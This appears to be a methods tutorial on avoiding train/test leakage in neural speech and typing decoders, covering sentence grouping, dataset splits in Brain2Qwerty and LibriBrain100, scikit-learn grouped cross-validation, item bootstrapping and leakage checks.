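Changing one word of a sentence gives it a new key but leaves most of what a model can memorise unchanged. Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem in *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, which introduced Brain2Qwerty, Meta's decoder for typed text. Participants read short Spanish sentences, memorised them briefly and typed them. In the MEG part of the study, 20 people typed about 5,000 sentences in total, but only 128 were different. Each sentence was therefore recorded about 39 times, and a random 80 percent split would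 put about 31 of those recordings in the training set.

Lévy and colleagues divided the 128 sentences, not the recordings, into 80 percent for training and 10 percent each for validation and test. Before that, they grouped similar sentences using TF-IDF, which gives each word in a sentence the weight

(times it occurs in the sentence) × log(number of sentences ÷ number of sentences that contain it).

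A word that occurs in every sentence has a weight of zero. The similarity of two sentences is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights, which is 1 for identical lists and 0 for sentences that share no word with a nonzero weight. The split was meant to keep sentences with a similarity above 0.5 together.

One of the sentences means "the chair causes the injuries". If "the" has zero weight and all other words have equal weight, its cosine similarity to "the old chair causes the injuries" is 3 ÷ √(3 × 4) = 0.87, and to "the chair causes the delays" it is 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67, so all three belong in the same group. "The chair blocks the door" shares only one of its three weighted words with the first sentence and stays separate. Paraphrases that share no words would also stay separate, which would matter for a decoder of meaning but matters little for a decoder of typed letters.

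The clustering algorithm starts with each sentence in its own cluster and keeps joining the closest clusters until none are close enough. The result depends on how it measures the distance between clusters. Suppose sentence B has a similarity of 0.6 to both A and C, but A and C have a similarity of only 0.2. If the algorithm compares the closest members of two clusters, all three sentences end up together. If it averages over the members, it joins A and B first, then leaves C out because its average similarity to the pair is 0.4, below the 0.5 threshold. B and C could then fall on different sides of the split. Only the closest-member rule guarantees that no two sentences in different clusters have a similarity above 0.5, and the paper doesn't specify which rule it used.

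The split supports a claim about new sentences from people who supplied training data, but not about words in general, because words recur across sentences. Without the final language model, 68 percent of characters were wrong in words absent from the training set, although Lévy and colleagues point out that such words tend to be rare. The full system averaged 32 percent over all words.

### Untangling the sentences in LibriBrain100

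*LibriBrain100* (Mantegna, Jayalath and colleagues, 2026) combines four kinds of speech with different patterns of repetition. One person listened to 68 hours of Sherlock Holmes audiobooks, 6 hours of podcast stories and two collections of short sentences, TIMIT and MOCHA-TIMIT. Another 32 people each heard two chapters.

The audiobooks are the simplest case. For the main participant, chapter 11 of the first book is the validation set and chapter 12 is the test set. The other 32 people heard only these two chapters, so Mantegna and colleagues train on the first half of chapter 11 from their recordings, validate on the second half and test on chapter 12. When they train on everybody together, they move the first half of chapter 11 out of the main participant's validation set, because the model would otherwise be validated on text it had trained on through other people's recordings.

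TIMIT contains ten sentences from each of 630 American speakers, but many speakers read the same text:

| Type of sentence | Different texts | Speakers per text | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | 2 | 630 | 1,260 |
| Phonetically compact | 450 | 7 | 3,150 |
| Phonetically diverse | 1,890 | 1 | 1,890 |
| Total | 2,342 | – | 6,300 |

In 70 percent of the recordings, the speaker reads a text that another speaker also reads. A split by speaker would keep most of this overlap, and the listener would have heard both dialect sentences hundreds of times in training. Mantegna and colleagues leave the dialect sentences out of validation and test, and drop every training speaker who shares a sentence with one of the 24 test speakers. They don't describe the same check between validation and test speakers. If those speakers share sentences, the test sentences could influence the choice of settings.

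MOCHA-TIMIT has 460 sentences, each read by a man and a woman. The recordings come in four sets. Sets A and D contain the same sentences in a different order, as do B and C. Mantegna and colleagues train on A and D, validate on the first half of B, and test on the sentences in C that don't occur in that half. The second half of B contains the test sentences, so it has to stay out of training.

From the 30 podcasts, they hold out one story for validation and one for testing.

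### Assigning groups to folds

Once every trial has a group label, software can do the assignment. This example uses scikit-learn for 10 people who each hear 100 sentences from four classes:

```python
import numpy as np
from sklearn.model_selection import StratifiedGroupKFold

person = np.repeat(np.arange(10), 100)
sentence = np.tile(np.arange(100), 10)
y = sentence % 4            # the class belongs to the sentence
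X = np.zeros((1000, 1))     # the recordings go here

folds = StratifiedGroupKFold(n_splits=5)
for train, test in folds.split(X, y, groups=sentence):
    assert not set(sentence[train]) & set(sentence[test])
    print(np.bincount(y[test]))
```

Each test fold contains 20 sentences and 200 trials, 50 from each class. The `assert` line stops the program if a sentence occurs in both the training and test data. With `groups=person`, the program would stop in the first fold because every person heard all the sentences.

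| Function | Keeps groups whole? | What it balances |
|---|---|---|
| `GroupKFold` | yes | the size of the folds |
| `StratifiedGroupKFold` | yes | the classes, as far as the groups allow |
| `GroupShuffleSplit` | yes | the share of groups held out |
| `train_test_split` | no | the classes, if asked |

`GroupKFold` puts each group in the test set exactly once and needs at least as many groups as folds. It ignores classes, so a fold could contain hardly any examples of one class. The scikit-learn documentation is inconsistent about fold sizes. According to the user guide, folds have similar numbers of trials without shuffling and similar numbers of groups with it, but the *GroupKFold* page links equal numbers of trials to shuffling. It is therefore safest to count the trials and groups in each fold.

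`StratifiedGroupKFold` gives the same guarantee about groups but only tries to preserve the class proportions. According to scikit-learn's *StratifiedGroupKFold* page, balance may be impossible with a few large groups, and the result will then be close to that of `GroupKFold`. The function assigns groups one at a time and can miss a perfect balance that exists, so researchers should print the class counts, as the example does. Balanced folds also resemble each other more than random folds do, so the spread of scores between folds understates the uncertainty.

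`GroupShuffleSplit` is useful for a single split, but the test sets of successive draws can overlap. `train_test_split`, which many people use first, doesn't accept group labels. None of these functions checks whether the group labels are correct, so two versions of a sentence with different group labels can still end up on different sides of the split.

### Grouping the tuning folds

Researchers usually choose settings by cross-validation within the training data. If the inner folds share items, cross-validation favours settings that help the model recognise items, as it did when Kim's ridge penalties collapsed. In the example, each outer fold leaves 80 sentences for training. With five inner folds, each fold's model should train on 64 of these and be validated on the other 16.

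This is easy to get wrong in scikit-learn. If a researcher sets the number of inner folds with a plain integer such as `cv=5`, the search uses ordinary folds and gives no warning. Group labels passed to the outer cross-validation don't reach the inner search by default. Senger, in a 2026 post on the scikit-learn blog, describes an experimental feature called metadata routing that passes them on. Researchers have to turn it on:

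```python
import sklearn
from sklearn.linear_model import RidgeClassifier
from sklearn.model_selection import (
    GridSearchCV, GroupKFold, cross_validate)

sklearn.set_config(enable_metadata_routing=True)
search = GridSearchCV(RidgeClassifier(), {"alpha": [1, 100, 10000]},
                      cv=GroupKFold(5))
cross_validate(search, X, y, cv=GroupKFold(5),
               params={"groups": sentence})
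```

scikit-learn's *Metadata Routing* guide explains that grouped splitters request the group labels automatically, so both levels receive them here. Without the feature, researchers can write the outer loop themselves and pass `groups=sentence[train]` to the search in each fold.

Some models also set aside part of their training data for validation, to decide when to stop training. That split is usually random and should be replaced with one that groups trials by item. Scaling and data compression should also be estimated within each cross-validation fold, from the training trials alone.

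### What a doubly disjoint split costs

The grouping functions accept only one kind of group. To test on new people and new sentences together, researchers choose both sets and keep the trials that fit. With the 10 people and 100 sentences above, holding out 2 people and 20 sentences divides the 1,000 trials like this:

| | 80 training sentences | 20 test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 8 training participants | training: 640 | unused: 160 |
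| 2 test participants | unused: 160 | test: 40 |

The split holds out a fifth of the people and a fifth of the sentences. Of the 1,000 trials, it trains on 640, tests on 40 and discards 320. An item-disjoint split of the same data would train on 800 trials and test on 200.

Adding a validation set with its own 2 people and 20 sentences wastes many more trials. The training set shrinks to 6 × 60 = 360 trials, validation and test have 40 each, and 560 go unused.

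Researchers can reduce the loss by rotating through five groups of people and five groups of sentences, which takes 25 training runs but tests every trial once. They can also use the 320 discarded trials as extra test sets, as Shubi and colleagues did, since the model hasn't trained on them. They can then estimate the item leakage for new people by comparing scores on the 160 trials in which new people hear familiar sentences with scores on the 40 in which they hear new ones. When participants heard different texts, a graph-based split like that of Yin and colleagues can discard much less data.

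### Why extra trials don't replace extra items

Some items are easier to decode than others, and recording more trials of the same items doesn't change which items happen to be in the test set. For a test with I items and n trials of each, the standard error of the average accuracy is roughly

√(b² ÷ I + w² ÷ (I × n)),

where b is the standard deviation of accuracy between items and w is the variation between trials of one item. More trials per item shrink only the second term.

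Suppose accuracy averages 50 percent and varies between items with a standard deviation of 20 points. Then b² is 0.04 and w² is 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21.

| Items | Trials per item | Total trials | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 4.6 |
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 |

Treating the 1,000 trials in the first row as independent would give an uncertainty of 1.6 points, a third of the real one. Brain2Qwerty's test set has only about 13 different sentences. If the difficulty of sentences varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the choice of sentences alone would add 2.8 points of uncertainty (10 ÷ √13), but Lévy and colleagues report an average error rate of 32 ± 0.6 percent.

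Researchers can estimate the uncertainty from items with a bootstrap, which imitates the drawing of new test sets:

1. Keep the trained model fixed and store the result of every test trial with its item key.
2. Draw as many items as the test set has, at random and with replacement. Some items will come up twice and others not at all.
3. Take all trials of the drawn items, counting an item's trials twice if it came up twice, and compute the score.
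4. Repeat this several thousand times.
5. Report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the scores.

RUNE is a decoder that ranks 50 candidate words for each word the main LibriBrain100 participant heard. In *Technical Report on RUNE*, Yang and Duan (2026) resampled sentences rather than words, with 10,000 repetitions, because the 3,172 words in the test set come from 797 sentences. To compare two methods, they scored both on the same resampled sentences and took the difference, which cancels much of the variation in difficulty.

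In one comparison, the observed difference was 2.77 points, and the middle 95 percent of the resampled differences ran from 1.10 to 4.71. Because the resampled differences were too high on average, Yang and Duan reflected this range around the observed value, which gives an interval from 2 × 2.77 − 4.71 = 0.83 to about 4.43.

Such an interval covers only the choice of sentences, not the variation from retraining the model. The test podcasts consist of a single story, so resampling its sentences can't measure how well the decoder would do on other stories. If the claim extends to new people, researchers should resample participants as well. Bootstrapping only a handful of items usually gives too narrow an interval, because the resamples can't include any other items.

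### Leaks in a record score

RUNE ranked the correct word in its top ten 64.12 percent of the time, averaged over words and then over the four kinds of speech. Chance is 20 percent, and the previous published result was 47.20 percent. Yang and Duan, who also worked on NeuSpeech, list several leaks in their limitations section.

The final system was chosen from 20 variants by its test score, which probably raised the published result only a little. It beat a simpler variant by 0.14 points, getting seven words right that the simpler variant got wrong and three wrong that it got right. Another variant did better than the final system on the validation data, with 66.39 percent compared with 64.22, but scored 63.87 on the test. Choosing that variant would have lowered the published result by a quarter of a point.

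The timing cue could be much larger. RUNE's encoder processes up to 50 overlapping windows together, so it can infer how long each word lasts, as in the experiments by Jayalath and Parker Jones. Yang and Duan cite those experiments but don't measure the effect on RUNE. Until someone trains RUNE on an artificial signal with the same overlaps, nobody can tell how much of the 64 percent comes from brain activity.

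Some TIMIT training windows also share samples with test windows, probably because training and test sentences played one after another in the same session. RUNE's windows run from half a second before a word to 2.5 seconds after it, so the window of a word near the end of a sentence extends into the next sentence.

Yang and Duan could not verify whether the model had trained on MOCHA-TIMIT test sentences. The hours that Mantegna and colleagues report give reason to worry that it had. If the four sets are equally long, A and D total 0.55 of the 1.1 hours, but the table lists 0.8 hours for training. The TIMIT hours for training, validation and test also add up to the whole collection, even though Mantegna and colleagues say they removed some speakers. Either the table counts removed recordings as training data, or the training data still includes some of them. Counting the sentence keys in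 the released files would settle the question.

### Checks and what they miss

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Count the keys that occur in both training and test | exact repeats of any unit that has a key | near-duplicates, overlapping windows, timing cues |
| Test one model on both known and new items | the gain from familiar items | cues that both test sets contain |
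| Train and test on noise with the original timing | scores that need no brain activity | recognition of items from the brain signal |
| Give items arbitrary labels | whether the model can recognise items | the size of the gain with real labels |
| Give a model only the item's identity | whether the item determines the answer | whether the recording reveals the item |

Counting the keys shared by the training and test sets takes seconds and should come first, but a count of zero doesn't rule out other shortcuts. Jayalath and Parker Jones found a timing shortcut in a split with no shared speech or sessions.

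The second check is the paired cross-validation that Kilgallen and colleagues developed for the Stanford pictures. It measures the leak directly, but it can't detect a cue that helps equally on known and new items, such as word length.

A noise control works only if the noise keeps the structure of the real input. If Jayalath and Parker Jones had used only the artificial signal without overlaps, they would have missed most of the shortcut. Cutting each window at the end of its word doesn't remove the timing cue, because the length of the window then reveals the timing. The model also has to train on the noise, which it did not do in BrainECHO's noise test.

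Arbitrary labels should be the same for all trials of an item, like the pseudocategories in the Stanford case. Scikit-learn's `permutation_test_score` instead shuffles labels trial by trial, so recordings of the same picture end up with different labels. A model that recognises pictures then falls to chance on the shuffled labels, which makes its score with the real labels look highly significant even if that score comes from leakage. To expose the leak, researchers have to shuffle labels between items and keep all trials of an item together. Near-duplicates should also share a label, or the check will miss leakage between them.

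The last check uses a lookup table and needs no recordings. The table stores the most common answer for each training item and gives that answer when the item appears in a test trial. Its score estimates a in the formula q(a − g) from the attention studies. If 70 percent of listeners followed the same story out of two, the table would score 70 percent, and a decoder could do as well without decoding attention. Under an item-disjoint split, the table has no entry for any test item, so its answers are only guesses. Researchers can build similar tables from participants, blocks or sentence lengths to look for other leaks.

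### What a paper should report

A reader should be able to judge the split without running the code. A paper should therefore give:

- the claim, and the units that have to be new for it to hold
- the numbers of participants, different items and trials in the training, validation and test sets, and how many trials the split discarded
- how the researchers defined an item, and how they found and merged near-duplicates, including the threshold
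- the number of participants, sessions and items that occur in both training and test, even where the overlap is intentional
- which data they used to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and how many variants they scored on the test set
- the score on new items, next to the score on known items if they have both
- the score of a model trained on noise with the same timing, and of a simple baseline suited to the task, such as a language model that knows only the sentence length
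- a confidence interval from resampling items, and participants too if the claim covers new people

Researchers should also publish the list of items in each set in a form that others can load. Anyone who reuses the list should count the keys again, as Zhou and Liu did with the ZuCo split they inherited.
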